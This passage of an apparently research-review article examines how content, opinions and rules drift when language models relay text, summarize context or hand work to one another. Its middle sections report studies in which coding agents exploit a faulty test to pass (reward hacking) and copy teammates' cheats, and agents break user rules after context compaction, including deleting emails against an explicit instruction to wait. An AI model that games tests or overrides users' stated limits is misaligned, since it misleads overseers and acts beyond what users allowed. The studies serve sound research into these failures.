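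A fuller version would also score particular claims, since two equally assertive texts can say different things. Before running any chains, researchers could remove details from a set of news stories and record how often the model fills each gap with each answer. Any details that the stories gain when relayed should be the ones the model supplied most often. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with a second model. Each model's chains should end closer to its own measured prior than to the other model's prior, which would be hard to explain by a shared instruction to be brief.

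Researchers should also rewrite texts from every part of the scale once and estimate a transition matrix from the results. If long chains end where that matrix predicts but not at the measured prior, the hops are consistent and the theorem's assumptions about the model are wrong. If they end somewhere else, either a single score per text omits something that affects the next hop, or the chains have not yet settled.

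## Do opinions and stated values survive being relayed?

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) estimated a transition matrix for opinions. They wanted to know whether a view stays the same when one person asks a model to put it into words and another asks a model what the text argues.

### From a stance to an argument and back

Liu and colleagues tested nine models on 112 debate propositions. In each trial, the model receives a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree or disagree strongly. It writes an argument of at most 100 words that fits the stance without naming it. A second call to the same model sees only the proposition and the argument, and picks the stance that the argument takes. They ran 100 trials for each stance.

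Guessing would recover the original stance 20% of the time. GPT-4.1 did best, at 68.6%, and GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, at 43.8%. GPT-5.4 averaged 59.3%. It kept "agree strongly" in 99.6% of cases and "disagree strongly" in 98.2%, but "agree" in only 14.7% and "disagree" in 13.6%. Most of the lost moderate stances became strong ones on the same side, which Liu and colleagues call polarization.

Polarization was the largest kind of drift in seven of the nine models. In the other two, GPT-3.5-turbo and Google's small gemma-3n-E4B, arguments more often flipped to the other side. The models also tended to turn neutral arguments into arguments for one side, which GPT-5.4 did in 29.7% of cases. In every model, moderate arguments became strong more often than strong ones became moderate. If the models only had trouble judging how strong an argument was, they should have made both errors about equally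 often.

The models behaved differently under the same prompts, so the prompts can't fully explain the shifts in opinion. Llama-3.1-8B kept "agree" 76.8% of the time and weakened "agree strongly" to "agree" 37.9% of the time, the opposite of GPT-5.4's pattern on the agree side. Gemma-3n-E4B turned 31.5% of its "agree" arguments into neutral ones.

Most obvious remedies had little effect. With GPT-4o-mini, Liu and colleagues reversed or shuffled the options, removed the randomness from the second call, added worked examples, and instructed the model in both calls to check its answers and revise them if necessary. The share of stances preserved stayed between 56% and 59%, compared with 57% by default.

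The self-check, which Liu and colleagues call reflection, raised GPT-5.4's score from 59.3% to 61.3%, or to 63.7% when the prompt asked it to check as an impartial reviewer. Adding medium reasoning effort, which makes the model work through more steps before answering, raised the score to 77.5%. GPT-5.4 then kept 72.2% of "agree" and 66.6% of "disagree", though its score for "neutral" fell from 72.1% to 60.7%. Liu and colleagues did not test the extra reasoning without the self-check, so the reasoning alone may account for most of the gain.

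To find out which call caused the drift, nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether "the use of AI should be abandoned". Most readers thought all 20 arguments written for "agree" disagreed with the proposition. One of them even begins by saying that AI should not be abandoned, so the drift had already happened in the first call. Most readers thought the 20 arguments written for "disagree" expressed plain disagreement, but GPT-5.4 labelled them "disagree strongly", so the second call caused that drift. This is thin evidence about how often each call causes drift, because it covers only one proposition, and an AI model may have an unusual default on it.

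### What repeated relays would do

Liu and colleagues ran a single pass and left longer chains for future work. The results below for longer chains are a calculation from their averages for GPT-5.4 with the default prompts. Because the published averages combine some outcomes, the calculation assumes that every flip lands on the strong stance of the other side, and that neutral arguments that acquire a side split evenly between "agree" and "disagree". These are the probabilities, in percent, after one relay:

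| Start | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Agree | 77.7 | 14.7 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Neutral | 0 | 14.85 | 70.3 | 14.85 | 0 |
| Disagree | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 13.6 | 86.3 |
| Disagree strongly | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 98.1 |

Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the probabilities after two relays. For example, "agree" can become "agree strongly" at the first relay and stay there (0.777 × 0.996), stay "agree" at the first and change at the second (0.147 × 0.777), or become "disagree strongly" and then "agree strongly" (0.076 × 0.011). The total probability of ending at "agree strongly" is 88.9%.

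| Start | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Agree | 88.9 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 8.7 |
| Neutral | 11.6 | 12.6 | 49.4 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| Disagree | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 96.4 |
| Disagree strongly | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 96.9 |

After two relays, almost all moderate opinions and half of the neutral ones are gone. Opinions stay on their original side for much longer. After ten relays, 90% of the chains that started at "agree" are still on the agree side, compared with 9% of those that started at "disagree". After a hundred, the figures are 86% and 61%.

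The last figure is unreliable because it depends on the 1.1% chance of moving from "disagree strongly" to the agree side, which has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. We would expect both numbers to be about this size if one of the 112 propositions flipped nearly every time and the others hardly ever did. In that case, leaving out that proposition would lower the chance to about 0.2%, and only about 17% of the "disagree" chains would have changed sides after a hundred relays.

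Chains that reach either strong stance therefore rarely leave it, like coin-flipping chains that reach all heads or all tails. A chain's final stance depends mostly on which side it started on, so we can infer little from it about GPT-5.4's own view of fuel tax. Extra reasoning would slow the loss of moderate opinions but not prevent it. If we ignore the rare changes of side, the best configuration would keep 53% of "agree" opinions after two relays and about 9% after ten.

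This calculation assumes that each relay passes on only one of five labels, which carries very little information. A chain that passed on the argument itself could preserve a moderate opinion better.

### Does the drift follow the model's own opinion?

Liu and colleagues did not measure what the models would say about each proposition without an assigned stance. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) compared models' own stances with the effect of a single edit. They asked models to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. They scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) before and after the edit, and separately asked each model for its own statement on the topic.

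The models tended to push posts toward the opinions they expressed themselves, but the correlation was 0.41, which accounts for only about a sixth of the variation. Atheism was an exception, because the models expressed positive opinions about it but made posts less favorable to it. A model's stated opinions are therefore a weak guide to how it will change the opinions in other people's posts.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modeled how such edits could affect a social network. In the simplest version, an edit turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the opinion that editing leaves unchanged. This is the same rule as in the fish chains, except that people also keep some weight on their original opinions.

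Suppose the average opinion is 0.4, ν is 0.8 and m is 0.8, so a single edit raises the average by 0.08. If everyone gives their original opinion a weight of 30% and has equal influence, the average settles about 0.13 higher than it would without the edits. As that weight approaches zero, the shift approaches 0.4 and the average approaches ν. In simulations on real network data, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the effect of one edit. Those simulations used edits from a real model, but people's reactions were simulated.

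Simulated people also seem to keep their opinions more often when reminded of them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave language model agents a starting position on an issue and had them discuss it. When nobody restated the position, about half the agents changed sides. A one-line reminder sharply reduced these changes in every model, and worked as well as having the agent argue for its position at the start. This supports the prediction that access to the source limits drift, although the experiment tested conversations rather than relay chains.

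### Three viewpoints become a framework

Many texts report several people's opinions without taking a side. Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed one such text about how organizations should manage personal data. It attributes three views to different perspectives: that wider access makes services better, that it creates privacy risks, and that restraint builds trust. It ends with the point that every approach involves trade-offs.

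After 100 hops, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained. The share of texts that mentioned trade-offs fell from 100% to 59%. The texts increasingly presented pillars, principles and numbered lists instead of people who disagree. Their average score rose from 1.33 to 3.29 on a scale from 1 (reporting viewpoints) to 5 (providing an analytical framework).

Few of the texts probably scored near that average. The final standard deviation was 1.88, close to the largest possible for an average of 3.29 on this scale, so most texts must have scored near 1 or 5. Apparently only some chains turned the debate into a framework.

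The same caution applies to advocacy, which rose only from 1.04 to 1.88 on a similar scale. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the relays changed how the issue was presented without favoring a position. But the final standard deviation was 1.46, so a minority of the texts must have been quite prescriptive. The scale also measured only how strongly each text told readers what to do, not whether the texts recommended the same thing.

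The lost views look much like the lost details in the library story, and most disappeared in the first twenty hops. A view counted as present only if at least two of its keywords remained, so a brief paraphrase could count as a loss. The framework language is better evidence of a pull toward the model's habits, because the model added it and it kept increasing over the whole chain. But the instruction may have encouraged it, since a message that passes important points to another AI agent naturally resembles a briefing.

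Readers gave relayed versions an average of 4.85 out of 7 for presenting multiple perspectives fairly, compared with 5.90 for the original. Those who read a relayed version also felt they understood the issue less well, but they were no more likely to think it had a single correct answer.

### Which arguments disappear

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested whether some arguments last longer than others. One text was about allowing apartment buildings in neighborhoods of single-family homes, and another was about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. Each text contained one strong and one weak argument in favor, and one of each against. Strong arguments were those that earlier research suggested people would readily think of and find persuasive. For the housing proposal, the strong arguments were affordability and the character of the neighborhood, and the weak ones were lower emissions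 and local democratic control.

After a hundred hops, strong arguments kept 25% of their eight key phrases and weak ones kept 14%. Arguments for a proposal kept 19% and arguments against it kept 20%, so there was little sign of a political preference.

Weak arguments kept more of their phrases when relayed alone. The environmental argument for new housing kept 34% of its phrases alone but 14% alongside the others. For the argument that a speaker might harm the university's reputation, the share fell from 38% to 15%. On average, relaying the arguments together lowered the share by 15 percentage points for weak arguments and 3 for strong ones. With only eight arguments, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), although some individual arguments changed a lot.

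This partly supports the prediction that unexpected content is lost first, because people tend to expect the strong arguments. But the weak arguments survived well on their own, so predictability can't be the only factor. The model may keep what seems most important relative to the rest of the text. The order could also have contributed, since in both texts the strong arguments came first and third and the weak ones second and fourth. Ghafouri and Ferrara would need to shuffle the arguments to rule this out.

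Readers of the relayed text about the speaker rated its fairness to both sides 4.46 out of 7, compared with 6.46 for the original. They considered safety more important and were less confident in their opinions, but their support for inviting the speaker hardly changed.

### Why one study finds polarization and the other moderation

GPT-5.4 turned moderate opinions into strong ones, while Gemini 3.0 Flash made confident texts about sweeteners more moderate. The studies used different tasks as well as different models. Liu and colleagues asked for an argument, which encourages a writer to make a case and leave out doubts. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts of a message, which encourages a plain report.

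The two scales also measure different things. The sweetener study scored how certain the wording sounded, while *Stance Drift* recorded which side a text took and how firmly. A text can therefore sound measured and still count as extreme on the *Stance Drift* scale. For example, one of GPT-5.4's arguments against abandoning AI recommends human oversight where the stakes are high and limits on dangerous uses. Most human readers labelled it "disagree", but GPT-5.4 labelled it "disagree strongly".

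Some of the polarization also comes from how the second call labels an argument. A relay chain that passes on only text has no labeling step. In a chain that alternated between text and labels, the wording could become milder while the recorded opinions became stronger. Scoring the same texts on both scales would show how much of the disagreement this explains.

Writing with a model's help may also make texts more neutral. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the essay question. These writers could choose their own stance, whereas Liu and colleagues assigned one. A model may push an assigned opinion further but make it easier for an undecided writer to stay neutral.

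### Which way unsupported statements lean

When a model adds something that its source doesn't support, the addition may well come from the model's prior. Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, examined such additions in answers about 21,727 American political news articles, which experts had labelled left, center or right. For each article, Llama 3 wrote a neutral question, and four models answered it using only the article. The study covers a single hop, so it concerns what enters a chain and not how it builds up.

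An automatic checker compared each sentence of the answers with the article. The share of sentences that the article contradicted or did not support ranged from 7.8% for GPT-4o-mini to 21.3% for DeepSeek 7B. Wang and colleagues then trained a classifier on left- and right-leaning articles and used it to label the unsupported sentences, leaving out those from center articles. The classifier labelled 67.5% of these sentences left-leaning overall, and 63.2% of those from right-leaning articles.

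Wang and colleagues found that these additions tended to appear where entropy was high, meaning that the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. In the three models with downloadable weights, average entropy was about twice as high for unsupported sentences as for supported ones. Among unsupported sentences, higher entropy made a left-leaning label more likely in DeepSeek and Llama but not in Mistral. The DeepSeek and Llama results are roughly what we would expect if a prior matters most when the source gives little guidance.

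The direction is less certain than the percentages suggest. The classifier had only two options, so it had to label even politically neutral sentences left or right. Wang and colleagues chose two options because a version with a center category was less accurate. The two-option version had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.74 on articles, and a single sentence gives a classifier much less information.

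Wang and colleagues argue that random classification errors would hide a real lean rather than create one. This is true only if errors are equally common in both directions. Suppose half of the unsupported sentences lean left and half lean right, and the classifier correctly labels 87% of the left-leaning ones but only 61% of the right-leaning ones. Its average accuracy would be 74%, but it would label 63% of the sentences left-leaning even though the set has no overall lean.

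A simple control would be to run the classifier on sentences that right-leaning articles do support. If it labelled far fewer of these as left-leaning, the case for drift would be much stronger. It would also help to have human readers label the sentences, with "neutral" as an option.

### When agents copy a cheat

An unusual action by one agent can persist through a chain instead of fading as later agents revert to the model's default behavior. Experiments showed this with reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told them not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

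Agents that used GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted. When the record contained only honest work, 4% did. The model's weights were fixed, so the increase did not come from training.

If these rates held in a chain where each agent saw only its predecessor's work, an agent would cheat 94% of the time after a predecessor that cheated and 4% of the time after one that was honest. In the long run, 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06), or 40%, of agents would cheat, far above the rate for agents working alone. This is only an illustration, since the agents actually saw a whole team's record, but it shows how copying can keep a chain away from its default.

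The agents' default behavior depended on a small change to the instructions. After reading that submissions would count as accepted if they passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, with no teammate's work to copy. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. But an automatic check can accept a cheat without anyone having changed the rule, so the agents' mistake resembles that of the jurors who take each other's votes as new evidence.

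But permission can't explain all the copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. Seeing the cheat also gave them a way to pass a test that honest code always failed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the effect depends on the model as well as the message.

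Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. The work had no labels showing whether the check had accepted it. One agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the initial cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final cheating rate was 12% instead of 30%.

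Warnings were much less effective when the check had accepted the cheat. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

Agents cheated less when the example of cheating was no longer in view. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Little of the tendency to cheat carried over, so in this case passing on only notes helped return the agents to their default.

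## Do rules given to an agent survive long runs and summaries?

In Vaid's experiments, an agent's tendency to cheat mostly disappeared when later agents received only its notes. Passing on only notes can also remove a good instruction. Long-running agents replace their own earlier context with a summary (compaction), sometimes dozens of times in one job, so a rule the user gave at the start lasts only if every summary includes it.

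### How compaction works

When an agent's history nears the limit of the context window, the software around the model, called the harness, has to shorten it. Harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI do this by using a model to write a summary (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, *Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). The harness often keeps the full record, but Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that in a long session with Claude Fable 5, summarizing it afresh for every request would add $13 and at least 26 minutes each time.

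The next compaction therefore starts from the previous summary. If a summary omits a rule, the agent can recover it only from another source, such as a file it rereads.

These summaries are likely to omit rules because they are meant to cover what the agent has done and what comes next, which they can do without mentioning that the agent must never email anyone outside the company. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reproduce a prompt from Anthropic's documentation with an instruction to include anything helpful, such as the current state and next steps, but no mention of constraints. The OpenClaw agent's prompt has a separate section for them. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 29 compaction prompts and found that 18 contain an explicit instruction to include the user's goals or constraints, 2 contain a weaker form of it,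 and 9 contain neither.

### One summary, nine rules

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow a rule after compaction. Each session starts with a rule, continues with a long stretch of ordinary work, and ends with a request that would break the rule. A program checks the agent's final action, for example whether it sends an email to an outside address. Chen tested seven models on nine rules, with three sessions per rule in each condition. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which the agent broke the rule.

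| Model | No rule given | Rule still visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 47 | 0 | 30 |

Five of the rules were specific to an organization, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on non-English emails. The other four were safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organization's rules and by 6 for the safety norms.

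The obvious interpretation is that agents go back to what they would have done without the rule. This could explain the difference between the organization's rules and the safety norms even if summaries lose both equally often. The overall violation rate after compaction is 64% of the rate with no rule (30% against 47%). If summaries lose both kinds of rule 64% of the time, and agents then act as if the rule had never existed, then to match the observed rates, agents without any rule would have to break the organization's rules about 78% of the time and the safety norms about 9% of the time. Both numbers are plausible, since nothing in a model's training would stop it from breaking an organization's rule by, for example, writing an email in French.

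This shows only that equal loss is possible. Chen does not report the two rates that would settle the question: how often each kind of rule survived in the summaries, and how often agents broke each kind when nobody had stated it.

Other results from Chen link the loss of the rule from summaries to agents breaking it. Three models judged whether 81 of the summaries still contained the rule. By majority vote, 18 did, and no agent working from these broke the rule. Agents working from the other 63 broke it in 40% of cases, not far from the 47% for agents without a rule.

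In a more direct test, GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when given a long history that still contained it, so length alone did not cause the violations. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary with the rule removed, and 0% of the time when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

DeepSeek and Kimi fit less well, because they did what the rule forbade more often after compaction than when they were given no rule. Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden request look like a normal part of the job. But DeepSeek did so in 16 of 27 sessions after compaction and 10 of 27 with no rule, a difference that could easily be chance.

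### A closer comparison with the default

Wang and colleagues provide a better test of whether agents return to their default. They inserted instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and let OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b respond freely to a later request. For six instructions whose effects are easy to observe, it complied in these percentages of cases:

| What the model saw | Compliance |
|---|---|
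| Full history without the instruction | 27.8 |
| Summary of a history with the instruction | 31.8 |
| Full history with the instruction | 73.4 |
| Summary followed by the instruction | 99.7 |

After compaction, the model complied barely more often than if the user had never given the instruction. Some compliance is expected even without the instruction, because one of the six instructions is to ask before acting and another is to act without asking, and a model's default behavior will usually satisfy one or the other. Wang and colleagues excluded responses that were too unclear to judge, so the percentages are less exact than they look, but the large gap between the second and fourth rows doesn't depend on those exclusions.

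The third row shows that compaction isn't the only cause. The model ignored the instruction about a quarter of the time even when it was still in the long history.

Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment shows the same problem with an action that matters more. The user asks an agent to go through 460 emails and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". Compaction happens once, partway through, and the user then sends a message such as "keep going". They made 20 summaries this way and continued from each one five times. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary.

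When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations, perhaps because the summary had changed the task as well as dropping the rule. In one published session, the summary replaced a request to suggest deletions with an instruction to delete promotional and spam emails.

Min and Chen found similar changes when they traced 35 failed runs on everyday computer tasks. In 15 of them, the action that made the run fail followed a summary entry that had changed the meaning of the task. One user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Nine of the 15 runs were variants of a single task, so the problem may be less common than 15 in 35. In all 15, the agent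 followed the summary even though the user's original request was still visible.

Summaries can lose information without favouring one side. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) compares two customer checks in which agents pass work to one another. In 8 of 10 cases in one check, summaries dropped a warning sign, which made the response too lenient. In 14 of 16 cases in the other, they dropped a fact that cleared the customer, which made the response too strict. The summarizer treated both facts as secondary. Similarly, agents' behaviour would still move toward their defaults even if summaries dropped every kind of rule at the same rate.

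### Who writes the summary

An agent usually writes its own summaries, so a model that keeps following its rules might be a careful agent or just a careful summarizer. Chen separated these roles by having three models continue from each other's summaries, using only the organization's rules. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, in percent.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
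|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM rarely broke a rule after reading its own summaries, but it broke a rule in about half of the sessions where it read a summary by DeepSeek or Claude. Its good result in the main experiment therefore came mostly from its summaries. DeepSeek also behaved far better when GLM wrote the summary.

Whether a rule survives summarization depends largely on the summarizer, but when the rule is lost, the agent's own tendencies affect whether it breaks the rule. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model continued from them. Each rate comes from only 15 sessions, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent is therefore too strong.

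Summary length matters too. As Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. This supports the prediction that a tighter bottleneck speeds up drift, at least for a single summarization step.

### Keeping the rule outside the summary

To keep a rule from being lost in summaries, the harness can store it separately and add the exact wording back after every compaction. Chen calls this pinning. It takes about 47 tokens, and it reduced violations to zero in all seven models. Pinning also did not make agents overcautious. In a separate test of permitted requests, such as a purchase below the spending limit, agents with a pinned rule completed 99%, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in their ordinary history.

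Some harnesses already protect certain text in this way. In Chen's experiments, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the harness preserves. Compliance fell by 50 points when the same rule was a user instruction and by 45 when it was a stored memory. The coding harness in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) rereads its main instruction files after compaction but restores nothing from the conversation. A rule that a user mentions in passing may therefore be much less protected than one written in those files.

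Pinning rules requires identifying them first. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a separate list. The list kept over 90% of the instructions, and appending it to the summary raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Telling the summarizer to preserve all such instructions helped much less. On ordinary chat conversations, retention stayed below 40%.

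These results support the prediction that returning to the source stops drift, but they apply to short, explicit rules that can be copied word for word. Agents don't always follow the source when a summary conflicts with it, as shown by the inbox agents that deleted emails despite a reminder and the agents that followed a reworded task even with the original in view.

### Repeated summaries

Long jobs can involve many compactions. In Chen's test of repeated compaction, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. Agents without a rule averaged 47%, so a rise to 78% would fit a return to default behavior only if the test mainly used rules that agents usually break when nobody states them.

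In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tracked rules through much longer runs. Agents had to rebuild existing software from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original or merely wrapping it. Although the compaction prompt included an explicit instruction to provide constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

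Part of this increase probably comes from a change in which models were being measured. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. At the lowest compaction threshold, Codex averaged about 28 compactions per run and Claude about 5, so late summaries come disproportionately from the model that omits the most rules. The separate curves for each model are therefore a better guide than the overall average. In those curves, summaries by both GPT models already omitted more than one rule at the first compaction.

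Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summaries kept 81% of them. They lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change. Judging with a second model gave higher losses overall but the same broad pattern.

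Salle and colleagues think a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, rather than on rules, which it needs only to continue correctly. Requirements also leave traces in the code, but an instruction to pause for review after each phase may exist only in the conversation. Wang and colleagues likewise found that summaries were worst at keeping instructions about how to reach an answer, such as always searching the web first.

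Their summaries kept only 17% of instructions on average, far below the 81% in the coding sessions. Most of these instructions had been inserted into conversations that had little to do with them, which makes them easy to overlook. But even when constraints were originally part of real coding tasks, no summarizer kept more than 28.6% of them. The models and prompts also differed, so neither 17% nor 81% is a general retention rate.

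### When a lost rule makes no difference

Leaving a rule out of a summary changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent wouldn't follow the rule without being told. Salle and colleagues found that between one compaction and the next, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept, a difference that could be due to chance. Among rules that became relevant again in the real coding sessions, agents broke 29% of the dropped ones and 19% of the kept ones, which is also inconclusive.

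In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke the software rules, it did so before any compaction, so lost rules can't explain those cases. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also found that rules could disappear from an agent's history or become weaker, but a separate test of behaviour produced no unsafe actions in 90 attempts.

These results don't contradict Chen's. Every session in *Governance Decay* ends with a request to do the forbidden thing, while an agent rebuilding a program may never have a reason to go online. Chen's 30% is therefore the risk of a violation when an agent is asked to break a rule, not the rate of violations in everyday work.

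### Drift while the rule is still visible

Models can also stop following rules when nothing has been summarized. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules at the start of a long debugging conversation. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn but 33% at the sixteenth. It included a required incident number in every response.

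This looks like a return to habit, since models tend to use bullet points unless told not to. Copying from earlier replies could also contribute, by reinforcing the use of the incident number while also repeating any bulleted lists that slipped through. Gemma 4 31B, however, followed the ban throughout.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested rules that conflict with a model's values. They gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule required agents to keep names and other personal details in exported user records to make them more useful, and the opposite rule required agents to anonymize the records. The other experiments set convenience and efficiency against security. The rule stayed in the system prompt throughout, and in half of the experiments,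 code comments included arguments for breaking it.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned the rule against privacy much more readily than the rule for it. The clearest case was GPT-5 mini under a rule to favour efficiency over security. When comments urged it to put security first, its violation rate reached 100% by the ninth task. Under the opposite rule, comments in favour of efficiency had little effect.

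This asymmetry resembles the difference between an organization's rules and safety norms in Chen's experiment. Models usually keep following a rule that matches what they already tend to do, even when a summary omits it or a comment argues against it. One exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which drifted away from privacy when comments stressed the value of complete data.

The comments may also explain some of the asymmetry. In one of those favouring privacy, auditors have found a critical violation and large fines could follow. This is a much better reason to reconsider than saving 150 milliseconds, so an agent with no preference between the two values might still respond more to it. To rule this out, Saebo and colleagues would need comments for each value that independent readers judge equally persuasive.

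Drift without any comments would be stronger evidence of a pull from the model's own values, but there was little of it. The main exception was a rule telling agents to write passwords directly into the code, which GPT-5 mini and Grok broke more often as the tasks went on. But a second check, which looked for deliberate violations, found none there, so the agents may simply have failed to follow the instruction.

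## How much of a delegated job survives many handovers?

An agent can follow every rule and still damage the work it passes on. Two experiments seem to disagree about how fast this happens. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), 19 models edited documents 20 times in a row, and even the three best lost a quarter of the content on average. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026), a strong model passed short briefs through six hops, and at least 97% of the facts survived.

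### Edits that undo each other

Checking an edited document normally requires someone to write out the correct result. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing each edit with one that reverses it. In one task, a model receives the accounts of a non-profit organization and splits them into separate files by type of expense. A fresh call then merges the files into a single ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes in either call, the merged ledger matches the original. Ten of these round trips make up the 20 edits.

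Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including Python code, recipes and sheet music. A program breaks each document into its parts and scores how well they match the original. A recipe loses points if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but not if it becomes 0.2 kg. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, scored 14.7, so newer models would probably do better. The exception was Python, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly.

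Average scores fall smoothly, but an individual document's score barely changes in many round trips and drops by ten points or more in a few. These sudden drops account for at least 80% of the total loss in every model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of documents had one in the first round trip, and 38.1% had at least one by the end. A steady pull toward a default would more naturally appear as a small shift at every step, like the fish that shrank a little with each reproduction. Sudden drops look more like accidents, although a model can also change a name or a category toward its prior in a single step.

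Laban and colleagues also separated missing content from content that was present but wrong. Missing elements made up 70–73% of the damage for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The missing elements are consistent with simple loss. The wrong elements could lean toward the model's priors, but the score measures only their distance from the original, so an arithmetic mistake and a familiar value in place of an unusual one would both count as corruption.

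GPT-5.2 did better on repetitive, highly structured documents and worse on those with a varied vocabulary, which hints that it may tend to alter text that is hard for it to predict. But these documents also differ in many other ways, and models have had a lot of training on code. A direct test would check, for every altered value, whether the model assigns a higher probability to the new value than to the original.

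The scores may even slightly overstate how well the models did. A model acting as a judge found that about one edit in six was only partly complete, and a half-finished edit is easier to reverse. On the other hand, the models had little help. Four GPT models lost about 6 points more when they could read files, write files and run code, but the software was basic. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the benchmark as a stress test and says commercial systems can limit the damage with verification steps and specialized tools, but it doesn't measure how much these help.

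### Twelve facts in five formats

Zeng's briefs are much shorter. Each is a handover for a job in software, logistics or incident response and contains twelve invented facts, such as who owns the task, when it is due and what is forbidden. Each model sees only the previous message and must write out the complete handover again in the same format. A separate model call then uses each message to answer twelve questions, and a program checks the answers.

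Zeng compared five formats. Two were ordinary prose, one of them with an instruction to include every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. The third was JSON, a data format, with six fixed fields such as "people" and "constraints". The last two were lists, one of short subject–relation–object statements and one of labels with values.

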